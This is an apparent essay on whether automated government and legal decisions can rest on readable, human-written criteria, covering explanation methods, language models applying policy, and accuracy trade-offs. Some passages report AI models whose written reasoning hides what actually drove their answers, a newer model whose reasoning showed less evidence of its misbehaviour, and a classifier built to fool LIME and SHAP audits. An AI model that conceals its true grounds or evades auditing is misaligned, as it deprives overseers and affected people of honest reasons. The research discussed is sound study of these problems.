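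A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. For example, the man would have passed with 2 points if he had paid by card, or with 3 if he had booked early. Both statements are true, and an expert can check them by rerunning the model. The CJEU suggested a similar kind of explanation for CK. But whoever writes the explanation decides which statement the man receives, and may choose the one about booking early because it is less likely to start an argument.

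### When explanations disagree or mislead

Data scientists often meet this problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

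Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ran four attribution methods on one person's result from one model. SHAP attributed a strong contribution to the first factor, while another method gave the ninth factor the most weight. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant when a common type of opaque model was used on a German credit dataset with 20 factors.

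The explanation can also change when the decision does not. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data and found that the models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when both gave a patient the same result. A lender could therefore choose between two equally accurate models partly based on the explanations they produce, and an outsider would struggle to object.

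"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" concludes that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The paper objects to post-hoc explanations only in disputes where the two sides want different things. A hospital and its doctors both want to find a model's mistakes, so several rough explanations may help them. A bank that has refused a loan has no interest in helping the customer prove discrimination, and it chooses the explanation method, the settings and the comparison group.

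*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that methods people treat as interchangeable often rank factors quite differently, with median rank correlations below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). But it argues that most of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities, so two of them can differ without either being faulty, as a mean and a median can.

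That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help the passenger, who asked why officers searched him and has no reason to prefer one quantity to another. A legislature could prescribe a method and a comparison group, so that every authority had to calculate the same quantity and the one being sued couldn't choose its own. Explanations would then be consistent, but somebody would still have to justify treating that quantity as the reason.

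An authority or company can also build a model to fool the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to build a model that rated people as high-risk solely because they were African American. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, so the researchers made theirs ignore race on those records and use it on real ones. LIME then named an irrelevant factor as the most important for every defendant in the test group. SHAP was harder to fool but still failed to rank race first for 84% of them.

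The experiment shows what a dishonest company could do but doesn't measure how often companies do it. Researchers are working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Bordt and colleagues say an inspector who could read the code might find the trick. Comparing the model's real decisions by race would also expose it, because the model had to keep discriminating in those decisions to have any effect. A court should therefore be careful with tests that change only the nationality in a booking, since a rigged model might recognise the altered copies, whereas the results for real passengers are harder to fake.

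### Looking inside a neural network

Large neural networks, including language models, have no trees or curves to read, so researchers study their activations, the numbers the network calculates internally as it processes an input. They can train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether those numbers contain information such as a passenger's nationality. But a network may contain information that it never uses, so a positive result doesn't by itself prove that the information affected the output.

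A better test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal step that represented Texas with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is evidence of how the model actually reached its answer, which post hoc methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs cannot provide. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

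A court could use such a test to confirm a suspicion. If a network flagged a passenger, an expert might suppress the activations that represent nationality and see the flag disappear, which would be strong evidence that nationality mattered. If the flag remained, that would not clear the authority, because the network might also have inferred nationality from a surname or home town and stored it elsewhere. These tools are much better at finding one ground for a decision than at listing all of them.

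Interpretability methods were still incomplete in late 2026, and companies did not rely on them alone. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI read its models' written reasoning but did not use techniques that look inside the models as a backup, though it was investing more in alternatives. None of these methods can yet turn a large network into criteria that a judge could apply to the next case.

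### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An authority might offer this text to the court as the reasons for a flag. It looks much more like an official's reasons than a list of attributions does, and a passenger can easily dispute a sentence such as "the ticket was paid for in cash". But he also needs to know whether the model relied on that claim when it flagged him.

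*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three qualities of written reasoning. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it includes all the steps needed for the answer, and is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reasoned. The paper measures only legibility and coverage. A clear and complete argument for searching the man could still hide that the model had reacted to his surname.

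*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for answers that the hint had changed.

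Those models are old now, but newer ones may be harder to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by reward or on text written by other models could make them better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

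draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the first of these findings and wants all leading companies to publish the relevant figures. OpenAI's own tests of its model GPT-6 Astra point the same way. According to the company's report, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

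Most of this research is about catching dangerous behaviour. A court reviewing a decision about a passenger faces a harder problem, because that decision may need only a few steps. A model may have to write down its intermediate results to complete a hard mathematical proof, but it can easily decide that a booking looks suspicious without writing anything, and then produce a plausible argument for the decision.

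Training a model to give good reasons could also backfire. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning may make the text a less faithful account of its decisions. If an authority trained its model on reasons that judges had accepted, the model might learn to write acceptable reasons whether or not they explained its decisions.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, are more hopeful. They reward a model when its reasoning carries more information about its answer, without specifying the content of that reasoning. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and its usefulness improved in all three. Such training would help a court detect reasoning that is unrelated to the result. It would not rule out a false ground that fits the result. If a model always wrote "cash"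 when a surname triggered the flag, its flags would still be easy to predict from the text.

### What a court could use

The table rates each kind of explanation against what a judge reviewing a flag would need.

| Source of the explanation | True grounds for this decision | Grounds the person can dispute | Check across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reading the criteria and counting results |
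| Feature attribution | Uncertain, depends on the method and comparison | Only if the attribution is right | Unreliable |
| Counterfactual | Partly, true but selected | Yes, for the fact it names | Little, unless experts produce many |
| Network internals | Sometimes | Only with an expert's help | Not yet practical for most systems |
| Written reasoning | Not guaranteed | Yes, but it may be the wrong ground | Unreliable |

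Experts can test an opaque model across cases without any explanation, so the last column matters less than it seems. Bordt and colleagues would have an examiner ignore the company's explanations and choose her own test cases, because she needs access to the model even to verify an explanation. But this testing would not give the man with the cash ticket a reason.

For him, an interpretable model is the only option in the table that reliably provides one. A counterfactual is second best, particularly if he can choose which changes to test, because then the authority can't show him only the convenient answers.

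### Is a later explanation enough?

Those who think explanation is enough can rely on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. CK complained that nobody would tell her why she had been refused, and the CJEU gave her a right to find out. The court did not require the agency to publish its criteria before scoring her, and it even treated the full formula as an unhelpful answer. On this view, what matters in law is whether a person can contest a decision, which she can do if she learns the true grounds in time to sue. People already accept this from officials and judges who apply vague standards and give their reasons at the end.

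Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell likewise argue that an explanation should help a person understand, contest and change a decision. They argue that counterfactuals, which describe what would have led to a different decision, can do this without revealing how the model works internally. Counterfactuals are most useful when the person can try again. If CK learned that an old address had lowered her score, she could correct it and apply for another phone contract the following week.

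The opposing view is that an explanation cannot supply a rule that did not exist when the decision was made. A woman who turns down a part-time job for fear of losing her housing benefit gains nothing from a perfect explanation of the calculation six months later. Hildebrandt, quoted by Bordt and colleagues, also says that data protection law requires a justification of the decision rather than an account of how the system reached it. An authority can justify a decision by pointing to a rule that somebody had the power to make. If nobody made one, a truthful explanation only makes it clearer that the rule is missing.

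How much this objection matters depends on the law. The PNR Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and an explanation written after a passenger is flagged cannot meet that requirement. In a credit case like CK's, the GDPR requires an explanation but does not mention criteria set in advance, so a true explanation may be enough.

An authority might try to meet the objection by promising to follow its own explanations. If it told one man that it searched him because of cash and a late booking, it would also search the next passenger to whom both applied. But the model's 400 trees might clear that passenger because he was travelling with children. The authority would then have to break its promise or overrule the model. If it always kept its promise, its officers would soon be applying a list of published grounds and using the model only to find grounds to add.

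## Can a language model be held to criteria written in words?

Written criteria constrain a language model well in cases that the words clearly settle. In other cases the model has to fill in what the words leave out, and how it does so can depend on which model the authority uses and on the wording of the instructions.

An authority that wants to rely on published grounds can write them first and tell a language model to apply them, instead of extracting them from an opaque model. The criteria are then fixed, readable and written by people, but a learned model interprets them in each case. People in the older debate over written rules versus learned models did not anticipate this combination.

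### From policy text to decision

Suppose a benefits office has a rule that anyone who leaves a job "without good reason" loses unemployment benefit for twelve weeks. A woman resigns after her employer moves the shop and her commute increases to two hours each way. The office gives a language model the policy, her file and a set of instructions.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, describes instructions of this kind for OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. The model first identifies the legal question, then finds the provisions that might apply and lists what each requires. It matches the facts to each requirement and marks any that the facts don't support. It then compares similar provisions, discards those that don't fit, and only then gives its answer. In the woman's case, it might write, much as a caseworker would in a letter, that she resigned voluntarily, that the separate rule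 on dismissals does not apply, and that a two-hour journey is a good reason, so she keeps her benefit.

However, the policy doesn't say how long a journey has to be. If the model in effect accepts anything over 90 minutes, that threshold is part of the decision criteria, even though no official chose it and no document contains it.

Other unwritten criteria can enter before the model reaches that question. If the file is long, an earlier step may summarise it and leave out that the woman looks after her mother in the evenings. The wording of the instructions can also change who has the burden of proof. "Check whether the claimant has shown a good reason" puts it on her, while "check whether the claimant had no good reason" puts it on the office.

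### When the law gives an answer

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that two other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman badly injured in a car crash sues the driver, her friend. The only question is whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to her damages. Nebraska would let her recover the full $750,000 for pain and similar harm, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000.

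In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, where judges follow a looser standard and choose whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

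GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the expected result in all 200 runs. Posner and Saran also tested seven other models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges may have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

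GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule, so its score looks like guesswork even though its behavior was completely consistent. It apparently preferred the law of the shared home state, whatever the text said. An auditor who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score.

GPT-5's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. Under that standard, courts consider where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, which may well be a legitimate reading. GPT-5 gave the shared home state decisive weight in all 100 South Dakota runs. The legal materials supported that choice,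 but GPT-5 still applied a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule.

### Changing the instructions

An authority that controls its criteria should be able to change them by editing the text, but an earlier experiment suggests that this doesn't always work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had aimed his support specifically at the crimes. Some versions of the case included a precedent that required this proof, and others included one that did not. The versions also differed in whether the general was remorseful or defiant, which was legally irrelevant.

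The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but the remorse did not, and the opposite was true of the judges. When the precedent supported convicting a remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so people's stated reasons can also omit the criterion they actually used.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Whether the general was remorseful still made no significant difference to its decisions, but the precedent stopped making a difference. GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89% of its opinions, so nobody could have discovered this change by reading them.

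GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But an office that edits its policy would still need to rerun test cases, including some that the edit should not affect.

### Rewording the question

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model reads a text the same way when the question changes slightly. They asked 15 models about each of 138 short insurance disputes in nine ways. One version asked whether a man called John was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the options or asked whether the model agreed that John was not covered.

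Across the 2,070 combinations of the 15 models and 138 disputes, a model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings only nine times. GPT-4, the only large commercial model in the test, did so for five of the 138 disputes.

The test was hard. In one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that John was not covered, which would confuse many people. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. But even with the four most troublesome wordings removed, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", in which someone who wants a particular result rephrases the question until the model gives it.

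According to a summary of a later study by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts were still a poor match for those of ordinary people. This matters for foreseeability because people who read a policy will usually give its words their ordinary meaning.

In one of the insurance disputes, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage when water suddenly escapes from an "internal source", such as a broken pipe or washing machine. Only 17% of the people asked thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. Its reading would have helped her, but a model could just as easily depart from the ordinary meaning at a claimant's expense.

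Models can also give different answers to identical questions, even when their parameters are frozen. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked three models which side should win each of 500 legal disputes, and all three sometimes gave opposite answers to the same dispute. A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. A supervisor who checked only whether the reasons made legal sense would have approved both answers in each pair.

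### One rule, several readings

AI companies have a similar problem with the written principles that guide their own models. In 2023 Anthropic published a "constitution", a list of such principles for its model Claude. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned the list into 56 rules and asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only "humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%.

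Few benefit policies are that vague, but the models also differed in how broadly they interpreted rules. All five tended to read rules broadly, some more strongly than others, and most read a few particular rules narrowly. An office that switched suppliers could therefore make "good reason" easier or harder to satisfy without changing the policy's wording.

He and colleagues tried two remedies from the law. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, for example by keeping closely to its text or by following its purpose. These instructions generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some worked for one rule and not for another.

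The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers had one model read each rule using twelve different methods of interpretation, and measured how far the readings disagreed by their entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of readings under which the response complies. H is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. A second model then reworded the rule to lower H. For a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average H fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the rewording.

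Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the clearer version only forbids promoting or condoning it. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, partly because the new rule requires less. He et al. had people check the revisions for large shifts in meaning, and they accept that consistent readings don't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

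A benefits office could use the same method to find its own unwritten criteria. It would have the models apply the draft policy to old files, then have officials settle the cases in which the models disagreed. If journeys of between one and two hours caused most of the disagreement, officials could add that a journey of more than 90 minutes each way is a good reason. The threshold would then be public, and a person would have chosen it. The method would miss any criterion that all the models agree on but the officials never intended.

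### How governments use these tools

Governments mostly use language models to prepare decisions that officials then make. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, says that the Home Office uses two such tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the claimant's case and one to search the department's policy information. In its evaluation of the pilots in 2025, the Home Office said that the summaries saved officials about 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview.

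According to Open Rights Group, the error rate was higher in later samples than in the pilot, and the department's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A summary that omits a threat against a claimant's brother can change the outcome, just as a new criterion could, even though neither tool grants or refuses asylum. The department doesn't tell claimants that it has used the tools, and a claimant who doesn't know that a summary exists can't object to what it omits.

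American agencies also stress the human role. Robles (2026) reports in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say AI won't replace the people who process claims. A member of Congress replied that some staff had reported incorrect information from the department's claims technology. Outsiders often struggle to find out more. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) explain in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for records of an AI-driven programme that decides whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance.

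Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia use some form of AI to look for errors in food-benefit cases. It also reports that the programme's national payment error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, counting both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. Not every error comes from a caseworker misreading policy, so the rate can't be compared directly with a model's, but it does show that people also misapply fixed written rules on a large scale.

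*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

### A real rule or only the appearance of one?

Supporters can argue that these systems restore what opaque models removed, because Parliament or a ministry writes the criteria, every office applies the same text, and every claimant receives reasons that refer to it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar case for using models to interpret legal texts, which is that they may be more accurate than a judge with a dictionary, more consistent, and much cheaper. The French Constitutional Council has already accepted a comparable division of labour for the Olympic cameras.

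The opposing view is that the model still supplies the criteria that decide the case, even though people wrote the words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and points out that doing so assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably provide it. If a hundred caseworkers disagree about whether a long journey is a good reason, claimants appeal, tribunals hear arguments, and the law gradually becomes clearer in public. A single model might settle the question for the whole country on its first day, without anyone noticing that it was open to dispute.

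Caseworkers also interpret rules and have unwritten criteria, so the objection to using a model has more to do with scale and with who can correct the interpretation. If one caseworker has an odd idea of what counts as a good reason, it affects only the people on her list, and a tribunal can tell her that she is wrong. An office can add the tribunal's ruling to a model's instructions, but the GPT-4o experiment shows why it would have to test whether the ruling had only the intended effect.

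The objection has little force against precise policies and much more against vague ones, because anyone can point to the error when a model misapplies "more than 90 minutes". But precision also limits the benefit of using a language model, since an ordinary program can apply a precise threshold once someone has entered the facts. The language model mainly saves people the work of finding those facts in letters, payslips and interview notes.

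### Which versions of the requirement it meets

| Version | Precise policy ("over 90 minutes each way") | Vague policy ("good reason") |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised-change rule | Yes, if a person approves every change to the policy, instructions and model | Yes, on the same condition |
| Frozen-model rule | Yes, if the whole configuration stays fixed until a new authorisation | Yes, on the same condition |
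| Readable-criteria rule | Yes, since anyone can apply the text to the facts | In form only, since the text omits the weights and thresholds |
| Human-written rule | Yes | Doubtful, since the model supplies what officials left out |

Oddly, the first column implies that a language model with billions of unreadable parameters can satisfy the human-written rule, while a learned points table with three numbers fails it. The model can pass because officials set the criteria in a precise policy, however complicated the machine that applies them.

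A precise policy also makes review easier than it was for the 400 decision trees. A judge can read the rule, look up the length of the woman's journey and decide whether the refusal was correct, even if the model's written reasons don't reflect how it reached its answer. Under the vague policy, the judge can still decide what a good reason is, but her reading helps only the woman who appealed unless the office then changes the policy or its instructions.

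## What would fixed criteria cost in accuracy?

Fixed criteria would reduce accuracy only slightly where a few recorded facts provide most of the information, as in many bail decisions. They would reduce it greatly in work such as reading X-rays, where nobody can write adequate criteria. The loss would fall between these extremes for decisions based on the large tables of records that banks, benefits offices and border authorities keep. On such data, the best opaque models increased their accuracy lead over readable ones in 2025 and 2026.

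People often confuse three comparisons. Studies of formulas against human judgment help to decide whether officials should use a formula at all. Studies of simple formulas against complex models measure what the readable-criteria rule would cost. To find the extra cost of the human-written rule, one has to compare criteria that people wrote with criteria that a program learned. A famous result about bail judges, for example, belongs to the first group and shows nothing about whether a bail model has to be opaque. (The frozen-model rule costs accuracy in another way, through drift.)

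### Formulas against human judgment

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed 25 years of research and found no study in which experts predicted better than a statistical formula that used the same recorded facts. One example came from his own department at the University of Oregon, where professors had rated 111 graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that combined a test score, college grades and how selective the college was reached 0.38 with weights fitted to data, and 0.48 when Dawes weighted the three facts equally. The committee's figure covers only 23 students, but other studies showed the same pattern.

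Dawes thought experts are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

Judges who decide on bail must predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases and simulated using it in place of the judges. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In a later paper, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes,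 according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), published the same year as the bail simulation, seemed to contradict this line of research. In the study, 400 members of the public, recruited online, each read 50 short descriptions of defendants in Florida and predicted which of them would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial program from the Loomis case.

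Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but they also found that its conditions explained why people had done so well. The descriptions contained only five facts, all of them useful. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and about half of the defendants had reoffended, so guessing was not badly misleading. When the researchers changed these conditions, the formulas were more accurate than people. For violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people who received feedback and 60% for those who didn't.

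The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would have scored about the same. A more telling test is picking the riskier half of a group. In one group with fuller information available, the half that people picked contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half picked by a simple statistical formula contained 80%. Judges seldom find out whether they were right, so their work resembles the harder conditions.

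These studies score everyone on one recorded outcome, but a judge may properly care about more than that. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, argues that individual judgment is most valuable when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to train an algorithm. The passenger on his way to a funeral is an example.

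### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bail studies share a problem called selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss a hearing only if a judge releases him. If a judge jailed a defendant whom the model would have released, the records cannot show what that defendant would have done if released.

New York's judges receive cases more or less at random, so researchers can partly test a model without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. Researchers can let the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 people whose real behaviour is on record. If fewer of them committed crimes than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge. But this method can't test what would happen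 if a court released the people whom every judge jails.

Otherwise, researchers have to fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants who went free. Those estimates could be wrong if a judge noticed something that isn't in the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this could matter in 165,000 bail cases. It assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could also double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by half a percentage point. With a trait that tripled the odds, they moved by about one point. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because every way of filling in the outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify (*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, 2026).

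*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that selective labels are common well beyond criminal justice. Border records show results only for people whom officers searched, so both the 400 trees and the learned points table would inherit that gap. A table that officers wrote from experience would have the same gap, because officers don't find out which of the people they waved through were smugglers. The problem is therefore a reason to distrust both sides' accuracy figures, but it doesn't favor written criteria.

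### Simple formulas against complex models

Jung and colleagues used their bail cases to find out how much a court would lose by using a table that a judge can apply from memory. Their table has two factors:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

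Under one version, the court releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points and sets bail for everyone else. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 8 and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record scores 12. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail. Using the table would raise that to 84%, and the estimated share of all defendants who miss court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest, an opaque model that combined 1,000 decision trees and used 64 facts about each case, did almost no better than the two-factor table.

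Dressel and Farid found something similar for reoffending. COMPAS has 137 features, but a simple formula nearly matched it using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018).

The bail result might not apply elsewhere, because in crime a person's age and record carry most of the available information. Jung and colleagues therefore built short tables for 22 public datasets, on subjects from tumour cells to credit. A program selected at most five factors for each table, fitted their weights and rounded them to whole numbers between −3 and 3. Such comparisons usually use the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person who has the condition higher than a random person who doesn't. Random guessing gets 50%. The short tables averaged 87% and random forests 92%.

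Part of the explanation is mathematical. A short table in effect adds an error to the score that a fuller model would give. If the scores and the errors both follow bell curves, then:

AUC of the table = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the fuller model) ÷ √(1 + γ) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number γ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of scores among people with the same outcome. If the fuller model has an AUC of 92% and γ is 0.5, the table's AUC is 87%. If γ is 1, meaning the errors vary as much as the scores, it is still 84%. Rough weights change everybody's score a little but leave most people in nearly the same order.

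Dawes had called the same effect a "flat maximum", meaning that weights close to the best ones give almost the same results. Even when two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and a formula that counts the second double produce scores with a correlation of 0.80.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when data consist of meaningful, well-prepared columns, so authorities should not assume that they have to trade accuracy for readability. The argument relies on the possibility that many different models fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If there are enough such models, at least one is likely to be simple.

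The invented records of 1,000 searched passengers show this on a small scale. The best points table flags 59 innocent people, the rule that flags everyone who paid in cash flags 155, and the original table with a threshold of 4 flags 117, yet their total costs are within 5% of each other. When the totals are this close, the authority has little reason to choose between the rules on accuracy, so it can choose the one that is easiest to read or fairest to travellers.

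Rudin claims that this often happens, but an authority still has to check whether it happens in its own data. The average loss on the 22 datasets was five points of AUC, which is small but real.

### The gap in 2026

Since Rudin wrote, a new kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, has overtaken the older ones. It is a neural network that learns, usually from millions of artificial tables, how to make predictions from tables in general. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model needs no training for a new task. The user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the next case's outcome from those examples.

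*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that compares these models with older methods on 51 datasets. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of progress in AI, 30 of the datasets have yes-or-no answers, eight have several possible answers, and 13 have numerical answers. For each dataset, the benchmark finds the method with the smallest error and calculates how far that error is below each other method's. The table gives the average of this shortfall for four methods. The last three had their settings tuned for each dataset.

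| Method | Can a person follow it? | Shortfall, June 2025 | Shortfall, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | No | Not listed | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, a model of many added trees | No | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, as a set of curves | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 30.6% | 33.8% |

The shortfalls grew because the best methods improved. If an explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 87% on some task, a method with 20.6% less error would have an AUC of 89.7%, because it would be 10.3 points short of perfect instead of 13.

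Readable curves now trail opaque trees by about four points on this measure, and they are slightly ahead of a tuned random forest, which has a shortfall of 22.7%. An authority that insisted on keeping something like the 400 trees could therefore claim only a small advantage in accuracy over a model people can read, though it could claim a larger one for a tabular foundation model. Rudin's "often nothing" was nearly true for the opaque models of 2019, but on average it no longer holds against the newest ones.

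A plain weighted sum does badly on TabArena, though less badly in some other conditions. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes datasets that require a method to predict cases from a later period or from groups it hasn't seen. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, Cheng and colleagues report a shortfall of 31.0% for the weighted sum and 27.6% for a tuned random forest. Kumo-Tabular is still far ahead of both, at 9.7%.

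An average over dozens of datasets is a poor guide to any one of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks. The best method depended on the dataset, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict which would be best. A ministry that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose with readable criteria has to run the comparison on its own records. In criminal justice, at least, machine learning may improve accuracy. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes two machine-learning models for British offenders that outperform the existing instruments.

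The new models would also be awkward to freeze, because a freeze would have to cover the past cases the model reads as well as its parameters. The leading model changes quickly, so any authorised version would probably fall behind within months. In September 2026 a version of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) came first in its developers' comparison, and two months later *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a newer version of another model, LimiX-2, ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

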